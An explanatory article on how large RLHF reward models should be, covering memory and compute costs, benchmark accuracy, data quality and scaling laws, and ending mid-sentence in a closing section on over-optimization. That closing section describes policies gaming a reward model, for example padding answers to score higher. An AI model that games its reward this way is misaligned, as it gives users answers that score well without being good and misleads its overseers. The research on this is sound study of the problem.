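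Using the same reward model for every policy also helped OpenAI measure how the policy's size affected the results. If each policy had a different reward model, a better result at 175B could have come from either the policy or the reward model. OpenAI removed that ambiguity by using the same 6B reward model and the same starting value model throughout, although it lowered the value model's learning rate for the largest policy.

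### The cost of matching a 175B policy

A rough calculation shows how much OpenAI saved. It depends on a few standard assumptions about how much memory and computation each model needs.

A frozen model takes up 2 bytes per parameter at the precision OpenAI used. A model in training takes up about 16:

- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction
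- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, the optimizer that OpenAI used

A model performs about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to read or generate a token. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, because calculating how to adjust the parameters adds about 4 more.

PPO with a KL penalty uses four models. The policy generates answers and trains on them. The value model processes the answers and also trains, while the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy process them without training. The table applies the assumptions to a 175B policy and gives computation in billions of operations per answer token.

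| Model | Memory with 6B reward and value models | Memory with 175B ones | Computation with 6B ones | Computation with 175B ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Reference copy | 350 GB | 350 GB | 350 | 350 |
| Value model | 96 GB | 2,800 GB | 48 | 1,400 |
| Reward model | 12 GB | 350 GB | 12 | 350 |
| Total | 3,258 GB | 6,300 GB | 1,810 | 3,500 |

With the 6B models, the total is about 3.3 terabytes, so holding all four models would take 41 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. With 175B models instead, the total would be 6.3 terabytes, which would take 79 GPUs, and computation would nearly double. These memory totals leave out the temporary results that a model stores while it works, which also need a good deal of memory.

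The increase in computation would probably have been smaller in OpenAI's final training runs, which mixed in ordinary text from GPT-3's training data to maintain the policy's general language skills. These runs used eight text examples for every answer the policy generated. Training a 175B policy on one token takes 1,050 billion operations, so eight tokens take 8,400 billion. If the text examples were about as long as the answers, total computation per answer token would be 10,210 billion operations with the 6B models and 11,900 billion with the 175B ones, an increase of 17%. The 175B models would still need the extra memory, and the instability would remain.

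### The value model accounts for most of the cost

In this example, replacing the 6B reward and value models with 175B ones adds 3,042 GB of memory. The value model accounts for 2,704 GB of that, or 89%, because it trains alongside the policy and the reward model doesn't. The value model also accounts for 80% of the added computation.

A developer can avoid most of this extra memory and computation by making the value model smaller than the reward model. OpenAI could have scored answers with a 175B reward model and started the value model from a separate 6B reward model. Under the same assumptions, this would have taken 3,596 GB of memory, about 10% more than OpenAI's arrangement, and 19% more computation, not counting the mixed-in text. OpenAI would have had to train two reward models, and the larger one might still have been hard to train. But its argument against a large reward model applies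 mostly to using a large value model.

GRPO leaves out the value model altogether. With a 175B policy and a reference copy, the choice then looks like this:

| Reward model | Memory | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6B | 3,162 GB | 1,762 billion |
| 175B | 3,500 GB | 2,100 billion |
| Increase | 11% | 19% |

A reward model as large as the policy therefore adds fairly little memory and computation under GRPO. The policy accounts for most of both because it needs eight times as much memory per parameter as a frozen model and performs four times as many operations per parameter for each token as a model that only reads the token.

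This probably made large reward models more attractive. NVIDIA used GRPO in both of its reports in the table and chose reward models several times as large as its policies. But the algorithm alone doesn't determine the reward model's size, since Shopee also used GRPO, for a policy far larger than NVIDIA's, and still chose an 8B reward model.

These figures apply to a scalar reward model, which only reads the answer. A generative reward model that writes out its reasoning has to process many more tokens, so its size has a larger effect on the total.

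### Small policies with large reward models

When the policy is small, a large reward model can need more memory than the policy, even though the reward model is frozen. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a 72B scalar reward model to train an 8B policy. The policy needs about 128 GB during training, and the reward model needs 144 GB. NVIDIA used no KL penalty in these runs, so it didn't need a reference copy of the policy. The total is about 272 GB, compared with about 144 GB if the reward model also had 8B parameters.

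The reward model also uses more computation per token than the policy. It performs 144 billion operations to read one token, while the policy performs 16 billion to generate it and 48 billion to train on it, or 64 billion in all. If the reward model scored everything the policy wrote, scoring would take more than twice as much computation as generating and training combined.

NVIDIA avoids most of this computation by scoring only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If the policy writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer, the reward model processes 400 tokens instead of 3,400, not counting the prompt.

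| Task | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the text and training on it | 3,400 | 218 trillion |
| Scoring the answer only | 400 | 58 trillion |
| Scoring the reasoning too | 3,400 | 490 trillion |

Using a reward model nine times as large as the policy to score only the answer adds about 26% to the policy's computation. Scoring would take as much computation as the policy itself if the answer made up 44% of the text. A reward model this large can therefore be practical for policies that reason at length.

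In NVIDIA's setup, there are two exceptions where the reward model scores the policy's whole output instead of only the answer. The first is when the policy reaches the limit of about 12,000 tokens without finishing its reasoning, and scoring that text takes about 1,700 trillion operations. The second is when the policy doesn't reason, so the entire output is the answer. One of the 8B policies trained this way on half of its prompts. Those outputs take little compute to generate, but scoring them takes more compute than generating and training on them.

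The relative increase looks large partly because the rest of the memory total is small. Moving from an 8B reward model to a 72B one adds 128 GB, which is less than two 80 GB GPUs can hold. For the 175B policy under GRPO, moving to a 175B reward model adds 338 GB but raises the total by only 11%.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* shows why parameter counts alone can be misleading. Its policy and reward model are both mixtures of experts. A mixture of experts divides part of its network into many small sections, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. All the parameters take up memory, but only the ones used for a given token (the active parameters) add to the computation.

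NVIDIA's policy has 31.6B parameters, so training it takes about 506 GB of memory. The frozen judge has 235B parameters, more than seven times as many, but takes only 470 GB. The judge performs about 44 billion operations per token, while the policy performs about 26 billion to generate a token and train on it. NVIDIA again omits the policy's reasoning from the judge's input.

A reward model can take up more memory than the policy but do less computation per token. In one test, *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) pairs the 7B policy Qwen2.5-7B with the judge Qwen3-30B-A3B. The judge has about four times as many parameters as the policy, but only about 3B of them are active for each token (the "A3B" in its name), so it does less than half as much computation per token as the policy does when generating.

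### Why developers pay for the larger model

NVIDIA says it chose the 72B reward model because larger reward models are better at handling answers unlike those in their training data. The policy changes throughout training, so it keeps producing such answers. NVIDIA and others have also directly tested whether larger reward models lead to better policies.

It can also make sense to train a small policy with a large reward model, because the policy runs whenever someone uses it, while only the developer runs the reward model, and only during training. An 8B policy takes 16 billion operations to generate a token, and a 72B policy takes 144 billion, so a smaller policy saves its users computation on every token.

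Limited memory is another reason for developers of open models to keep their policies small. *Gemma 2* notes that total memory often limits the use of open models on standard devices. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 9B model takes up about 18 GB, which fits on some home computers, while a 90B model would need 180 GB. This limit doesn't apply to the reward model, because users don't need to run it.

Google also used larger models to help its smaller ones in other ways. During pretraining, the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models learned to match the probabilities a larger teacher model gave to each possible next token, which Google describes as a way to give a small model better information at each training step. A larger model also wrote most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Using a reward model ten times as large as the policy fits this approach, although Google doesn't say this was its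 reason.

### Why some developers match the sizes

For Llama 2, Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat models, so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts because it can't distinguish them from real ones. Starting from a chat model's checkpoint also makes the reward model the same size as that chat model.

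A policy and reward model of the same size can save memory by sharing parameters. DeepMind's Sparrow models shared 64 of their 80 layers, which stayed frozen. If each layer has the same number of parameters, 56B of each model's 70B parameters were frozen and 14B were trained. The shared layers take up 112 GB, the policy's own layers 224 GB during training, and a frozen reward model's own layers 28 GB. The total is 364 GB, compared with 1,260 GB for a fully trained 70B policy and a separate 70B reward model.

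Much of that saving comes from training fewer of the policy's parameters. But sharing also means the 70B reward model adds only 28 GB, as much as a separate 14B model would. Sharing works only if both models come from the same backbone and leave the same layers unchanged, so a developer who wants to train the whole policy can't use it.

DeepSeek-V4 shares even more, since the policy itself acts as the judge. A separate frozen copy of its largest version would take up about 3.2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Using the policy as the judge saves that memory, but not the computation needed for judging.

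### Using a reward model that already exists

Some developers choose a reward model mainly for convenience. The Apertus researchers used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model, to score answers on uncontroversial topics. Skywork had trained it on 26 million preference pairs, which humans and AI had selected and labelled. That is more than 300 times as many as NVIDIA used for its 72B reward model. Few developers could collect that much data just to get a reward model of a more suitable size.

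Apertus also avoided the compute usually needed to run a reward model during policy training. It used offline training, in which the reward model scores a fixed collection of answers and the policies then train on the stored scores. The reward model doesn't need to be in memory while a policy trains, and scoring takes the same amount of compute whatever the policy's size, because every policy can use the same scores. However, the scores don't cover new answers that the policy would produce as it changes.

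Shopee used reward models with 8B parameters for two generations. For CompassMax-V3, it used a scalar model built on Skywork's second series. For CompassMax-V3-Thinking, it trained a generative model from a Qwen3 model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. On Shopee's own test, the generative model was right 83.8% of the time and the scalar model 64.3%.

The test somewhat favoured the new model, which Shopee had trained on 19,000 examples from online retail and 6,000 ties. The new model recognized 98.8% of the ties in the test, compared with 51.2% for the old one. Even so, Shopee got a reward model that suited its purposes much better without making it larger, so the company had less reason to pay for a bigger one.

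Even a developer who builds a new reward model usually has to choose from the sizes that other companies have released. The Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models that NVIDIA tested as backbones came in 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, so none exactly matched an 8B policy.

Developers can also reuse large reward models. NVIDIA has published the 235B reward model from *Nemotron 3 Nano*, so other developers can use it without paying to train it. NVIDIA reused the recipe and the RLHF dataset in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*.

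### One reward model for several policies

A developer who trains policies in several sizes with a single reward model can match the size of at most one policy. InstructGPT's reward model matched only the 6B policy, and Apertus's matched only the 8B one.

Separate reward models for policies of different sizes would need the same preference data but more training. NVIDIA, for example, trained a 72B reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers, or 164,000 answers in total. An RLHF run then took around 800 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt, so the reward model scored about 819,000 answers. Training takes three times as much computation per token as scoring. If the answers in both datasets were about the same length, training the reward model took about 60% as much computation as using it for one run.

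Building the reward model took substantial resources, but NVIDIA did it only once and used the model for three finished policies, two with 8B parameters and one with 14B, as well as in trial runs. As a developer trains more policies with the same reward model, building it accounts for a smaller share of the total resources and scoring accounts for a larger one.

Policies that share a reward model are also trained to the same standard. If two reward models reward different amounts of detail, the policies trained on them may differ in style as well as ability. That could be a nuisance for a company that sells several sizes of the same assistant.

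A shared reward model may not suit every policy equally well, though. Dou and colleagues found that the same reward models raised some policies' scores more than others, and Raychev and colleagues conclude that developers need to consider the capacities of the judge and the policy together.

### Running the reward model on separate machines

A large reward model can run on its own group of GPUs, separate from the policy, and evaluate answers from several training runs. This is possible because the policy sends its answer as text and the reward model returns a number or a verdict. Neither model needs access to the other's parameters unless the developer shares layers between them, as DeepMind did.

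A frozen reward model is also easier to run this way than the policy. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* explains that after every training step, the system has to copy the policy's updated parameters back to the machines that generate text. The reward model's parameters don't change during the run, so the machines only have to load them once.

Keeping all the GPUs busy is difficult when training uses both a policy and a reward model. If each stage waits for the one before it to finish, the reward model's GPUs are idle while the policy generates, and the policy's GPUs are idle while the reward model scores. Putting both models on the same GPUs avoids some of this waiting, but the models then have to share memory or take turns. A larger reward model makes the problem harder because it needs more GPUs, which may be idle much of the time.

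Shopee reduced the waiting by scoring each answer as soon as the policy finished it. Some answers take much longer than others, so the reward model can score the short ones while the policy is still writing the long ones. This cut the time spent on the reward stage by about 85%, but it barely sped up training overall. Another improvement had already brought training to 1.16 times its original speed, and overlapping the stages raised that to 1.17.

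These numbers imply that the reward stage had been taking about 1% of the total time, or perhaps 2% allowing for rounding. Generating the answers took most of the time. Shopee's test used 256 H100 GPUs and outputs of up to 32,000 tokens, which the policy writes one token at a time. The reward stage also included programs that checked math and code, so the 8B reward model's own share was probably smaller still.

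Shopee also had to convert the policy's tokens back into ordinary text before scoring them. This conversion was a bigger bottleneck than the reward model and could take as much as 20% to 30% of the total time. The other improvement, spreading the conversion over several processors, made training 16% faster overall.

Shopee's results suggest that it could have used a larger reward model without slowing training much, at least while its policy was writing such long outputs. They don't show that a larger reward model would have improved the policy, and a much larger one that wrote long judgements could have become a bottleneck.

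## Are larger reward models more accurate, or does data matter more?

Size and data both matter. With the same training data, a larger reward model usually predicts preferences more accurately, especially when judging an answer takes knowledge. But better data can outweigh a large difference in size. In 2025, a 1.7B reward model had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. Adding more data without checking its quality can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

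### What accuracy means

Developers usually set aside some preference pairs before training to test the reward model. Its accuracy is the percentage of these pairs in which it scores the answer the labeler chose higher than the other answer.

Even a perfect reward model would not reach 100% accuracy, because labelers disagree. Suppose 75 out of 100 labelers would pick answer A about the moon landing, and the test records the choice of one of them at random. The best strategy is to always predict A, which is right 75% of the time. Two random labelers would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for both picking A, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for both picking B). A reward model that has learned the majority view can therefore predict a labeler's choice better than another labeler can.

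The rate at which labelers agree gives only a range for a reward model's highest possible accuracy. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time. If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, about 84% would favour the more popular answer, and the maximum would be 84%. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum would be 73%. Any other mix of pairs would give a maximum between these two figures.

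Noisy test labels also make reward models look closer in accuracy than they are. Suppose 20% of the labels in a test are wrong. A reward model that picks the better answer 90% of the time will score 74%, and one that picks it 80% of the time will score 68%, so a difference of 10 points shrinks to 6.

Even experts disagree about close cases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of a sample of summary comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels for each pair raised labelers' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But this takes three times the work, so OpenAI usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

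### What RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure

Held-out accuracy is hard to compare between developers because each tests on its own pairs of answers. RewardBench provides a shared set of pairs for this comparison. Its hard chat questions mostly pair a good answer with one that looks good but has a subtle flaw, such as ignoring part of the instructions.

High scores on RewardBench have become less informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard was less varied than its length suggested.

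RewardBench 2 is harder than RewardBench because the reward model has to score a good answer above several bad ones. With three bad answers, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that scores the good answer above any one bad answer 80% of the time would score it above all three about 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Skywork's earlier 8B model scored 93.1 on RewardBench and 71.8 on RewardBench 2.

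The newer benchmark has six categories: factual accuracy, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The ties category uses prompts with several equally good answers, which should get similar scores. Greater size had not fixed the low scores in precise instruction following, where two earlier 8B scalar models scored 42.5 and 45.0 and a 70B one scored 41.9.

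### Early results on size and data

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The models had 160M to 13B parameters, and the training sets had 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size raised accuracy about as much as tripling the data.

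Their 6.7B model came close to the accuracy of a single human. On summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, and a 1.3B reward model agreed with them 62.4% of the time. But the larger model was still biased towards longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7B model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

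In Anthropic's 2022 experiments on dialogue, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size, so each doubling of either added about as many points as the one before. The pattern was less regular on some other data, including OpenAI's summary comparisons.

Huang and colleagues repeated OpenAI's summary experiment in 2024 with Pythia, a family of open models. Over four training runs at each size, average reward model accuracy was 62.8% at 1B, 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. Accuracy rose by about 2.8 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 1.5 between the last two, so the benefit of size was already shrinking.

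They also broke the results down by how sure the labelers had been. OpenAI's labelers had used a nine-point scale that ran from certain that one summary was better to certain that the other was.

| Labeler's rating | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sure of one summary) | 69.3 | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| 4 (nearly undecided) | 58.0 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| 6 (nearly undecided) | 56.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| 9 (sure of the other) | 69.4 | 74.4 | 76.5 |

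The 6.9B model was 7 to 10 points more accurate than the 1B model when labelers were sure, but at most 2 points more accurate when they were nearly undecided. No model can reliably predict a choice that is close to a coin toss. A rating of 1 on OpenAI's scale is as decisive as a 9, but Huang and colleagues took it to mean very low confidence and were surprised by the high accuracy there.

These experiments tested reward models on data the same as or similar to the kind they had trained on. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) used four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 pairs and also tested the models on RewardBench. More data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but the gain varied between datasets, and larger models gained less from each doubling of the data. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Extra pairs can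 therefore make a reward model more accurate on one dataset without making it more accurate in general.

### Which judgements improve with size

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models on much more data in *WorldPM*. Nobody could label enough pairs by hand, so they followed Anthropic in using votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters for one pass over these pairs.

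The researchers had chosen Stack Exchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. A 7B reward model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on Stack Exchange, 77.0 after Reddit and 69.0 after Quora. The three datasets were the same size, so the 15-point gap came from the content and the votes. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 83.3, which suggests that much of what the model learned wasn't specific to any one subject.

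The researchers measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets, which they sorted into three groups. The table shows how the loss changed as each model trained on more pairs.

| Type of judgement | Example | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Noticing a false statement in a well-written answer | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective | Preferring the correct solution to a problem | No improvement on any test | Improved on some tests, worsened on others | Improved on all tests |
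| Subjective | Predicting which answer people like better | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Size made the clearest difference to objective judgements. The 7B model improved slightly at judging basic programming and instruction following, but got worse on harder code and graduate-level science questions. A plausible reason for the gap is that a vote records which answer people preferred but not why, so a model that can't work out the right answer may learn from the preferred answer's style instead. Only three sizes were tested, so it is unclear where between 7B and 72B the change happens.

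On subjective judgements, the 1.5B model did worse than the other two, but the 72B model was no better than the 7B one. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding an improvement. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more training, its accuracy rose on the shorter-answer pairs and stayed about the same on the others, which means it was learning to rely less on length.

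This can lower a reward model's score on a subjective test if the people or models that labelled the test favour long, heavily formatted answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model beat the 7B model on two of the three subjective tests and fell slightly behind on the third, which GPT-4 had labelled. Training on more pairs still brought no improvement, so style explains some of why the larger model had not done better, but not why more data failed to help.

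### Comparing size and data directly

Wang and colleagues also trained 7B and 72B reward models on ordinary preference datasets, without the Stack Exchange stage. One dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 pairs labeled by trained annotators, while another, RLHFlow, has about 800,000 pairs. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent, adjusted for style.

| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
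|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes on chatbot answers | 63.3 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 63.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |
| Correct solutions in mathematics | 71.0 | 79.0 | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| Good-looking answers with errors or off-topic content | 78.9 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 60.5 |

The larger dataset helped more than the larger model in predicting human votes. The larger model helped more on knowledge questions, where the two together added over 15 points. In mathematics, the dataset accounted for nearly all of the improvement. But on another test drawn from the same mathematics problems, the 72B model beat the 7B one by 11 points when both were trained on the larger dataset, so the result depends on which answers the test compares.

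Both models were about 10 points less accurate on harmlessness when trained on the larger dataset. The datasets also differ in content, and RLHFlow may contain labels that conflict with the harmlessness test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size. It does show that a dataset more than 100 times as large can be worse for a particular purpose.

The Stack Exchange stage helped less when there was more ordinary preference data. It raised the 72B model's accuracy on knowledge questions by 4.8 points with the 7,000 pairs and by 0.3 points with the 800,000.

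### Small models with better data

Skywork kept its models small and worked on the labels instead. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used people and language models to check them. The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Each round had four main steps:

1. People checked the labels on a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked.
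2. A reward model trained on pairs with labels from language models, and the researchers tested it on the human-checked pairs.
3. A search program looked for unchecked pairs similar to the ones in the test. It retrieved up to eight for each pair that the reward model had judged wrongly, and fewer for those it had judged correctly.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.

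In the third step, the number of similar pairs added depended on the probability $p$ that the reward model gave to the correct choice. If the model was right, the number was $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a $p$ of 0.6 added four pairs and a $p$ of 0.95 added one. This concentrated the labeling on the reward model's weaknesses.

The second stage was automatic. A pair stayed in if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its original label; otherwise, language models made the decision. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, helped filter the data. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

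Liu, Zeng and colleagues used it to train scalar reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares some of these models with earlier open models. The last column shows the average score over seven benchmarks, including the two RewardBenches.

| Reward model | Size | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first series (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
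| Skywork, first series (Gemma 2) | 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1) | 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
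| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |

The 1.7B model beat the 70B one on average and on five of the seven benchmarks, but lost on both RewardBenches. Comparing the two 8B Llama models comes closest here to testing data alone, since they are the same size and from the same Llama generation. The newer one scores 16.7 points higher on average. On RewardBench the gap is only 3.3 points, because the older model was already near the top of the scale.

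Size still mattered among the models trained on the new data. The 8B Qwen model averaged 8.4 points more than the 0.6B one, and the 8B Llama model averaged 13.5 points more than the 1B one. The gap between those two Qwen models was much wider on RewardBench 2's factual questions (58.2 and 79.8) than in mathematics (71.6 and 77.0). Skywork didn't try anything larger than 8B because of the cost of training and deployment. Its results therefore show that small models with good data can beat older large ones, but not how well a 70B model would do with the same 26 million pairs.

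In experiments on an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model. Adding checked pairs improved it steadily, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8B model to outperform the best earlier 70B model.

Human checking made the largest difference. In a test of the first round, pairs filtered by language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, human labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and two answers, and 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools.

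Skywork trained another version of its best 8B model with the rejected pairs added and their labels reversed, and the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were apparently wrong, which helps explain why adding unchecked pairs had helped so little.

### How far more comparisons can improve the answers

A more accurate reward model is useful because it can find better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much better those answers can get as the number of comparisons grows. In their mathematical model, the gain in average quality over the starting policy is limited to roughly

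$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ is the KL budget, the maximum KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain depends on the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

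The square root and the logarithm come from picking the best of several random answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is about 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the last because extremely good answers are rare. For $n$ answers, the best one's average quality can't exceed $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean.

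The KL budget limits how many answers the policy can effectively choose from. Always picking the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of at most about $\log n$, so a budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers. Substituting $e^K$ for $n$ in $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ gives $\sqrt{2K}$.

The number of comparisons limits how well the developer can recognize the best answer. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and, in this mathematical model, gives no information about others. The chosen answer therefore can't be better on average than the best of about $2pM$ relevant answers. Allowing a larger KL divergence won't help once this limit is reached.

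Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law. The proof ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers by how often they win when every pair is compared once. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, each of 774 answers is compared with the 773 others, so one wrong label has little effect on an answer's rank.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model from NVIDIA as the gold model, whose scores counted as true quality. It labelled pairs of answers that a 4B Qwen3 model had written to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored its choices. Because picking from too many answers can lower true quality, the researchers recorded each proxy's highest gain.

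For the 0.6B proxies, the proposed law, based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain. A curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The plain logarithm of $M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the proposed law when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the proposed law fit slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. These results are strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root.

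If the law holds, returns diminish severely. As the number of comparisons $M$ grows from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.5 to 3.6. Another increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 4,000 times as many.

Instead of human labels, this experiment used noisy labels that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whereas people can make systematic mistakes that don't average out. The researchers also didn't train any policies. They tried best-of-n and a method that approximates reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. Both use only answers the starting policy has already written, whereas a policy's answers change during training.

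The law has no term for the reward model's size, and the researchers fitted a separate curve for each size. Their mathematical model treats any answer outside the comparisons as unknown, but a real reward model can judge new answers using what its backbone learned in pretraining. If a larger backbone makes each comparison informative about more prompts, it would have the same effect as a larger $p$. Since the formula multiplies $p$ by $M$, doubling $p$ would help as much as doubling the number of comparisons.

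## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard against a small reward model?

The policy learns to write answers that score well without being good. At first, training raises both the reward model's score and the real quality of the answers. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization. With a smaller reward model, quality tends to peak sooner and at a lower level.

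### How an error in the scores spreads

Longer answers often win comparisons because they tend to contain more information. Suppose a small reward model has learned only that longer is better. It gives answer A about the moon landing a score of 1.3 and gives 1.6 to a version that adds "It was a very big day and everyone was very excited." A six-year-old learns nothing from the extra sentence. But the padded answer scores above the average for its group, so training makes answers like it more likely. Later groups contain more padded answers, the longest of them score highest, and the policy's answers keep getting longer.

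The rule may have worked well on the answers that people compared, which were all of ordinary length. But the policy soon writes longer answers than any of those, and the preference data contains no examples from which the reward model could learn that padding eventually makes an answer worse.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1.4B policy trained against a 44M reward model. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy named the right one, but then wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called it "a major hub". The reward model seemed to favour long answers regardless of content.

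An error can do damage even if it is rare at first. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. Best-of-10 returns a flawed answer about 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always. Yet the flaw would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.

### Gao's experiment

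Measuring over-optimization with human labelers would be very expensive, because tracking quality throughout training takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a gold reward model, the 6B model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as true quality.

The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers used 90,000 pairs to train proxy reward models with 3M to 3B parameters and kept the rest for testing. They also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because they were barely better than guessing. They then optimized a 1.2B policy against each remaining proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty in one set of runs and best-of-n in another, and recorded the gold score throughout.

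The table shows what best-of-n chose for one prompt, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12M proxy.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | -0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | -0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

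The proxy's top score never falls as answers are added, because the maximum of a larger set is at least as high. But once there are 30 answers to choose from, the proxy no longer picks the right one, a sponge. The gold model also makes mistakes, scoring the pothole above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the pattern becomes clear only when results are averaged over many prompts.

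### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had gone by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. They found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

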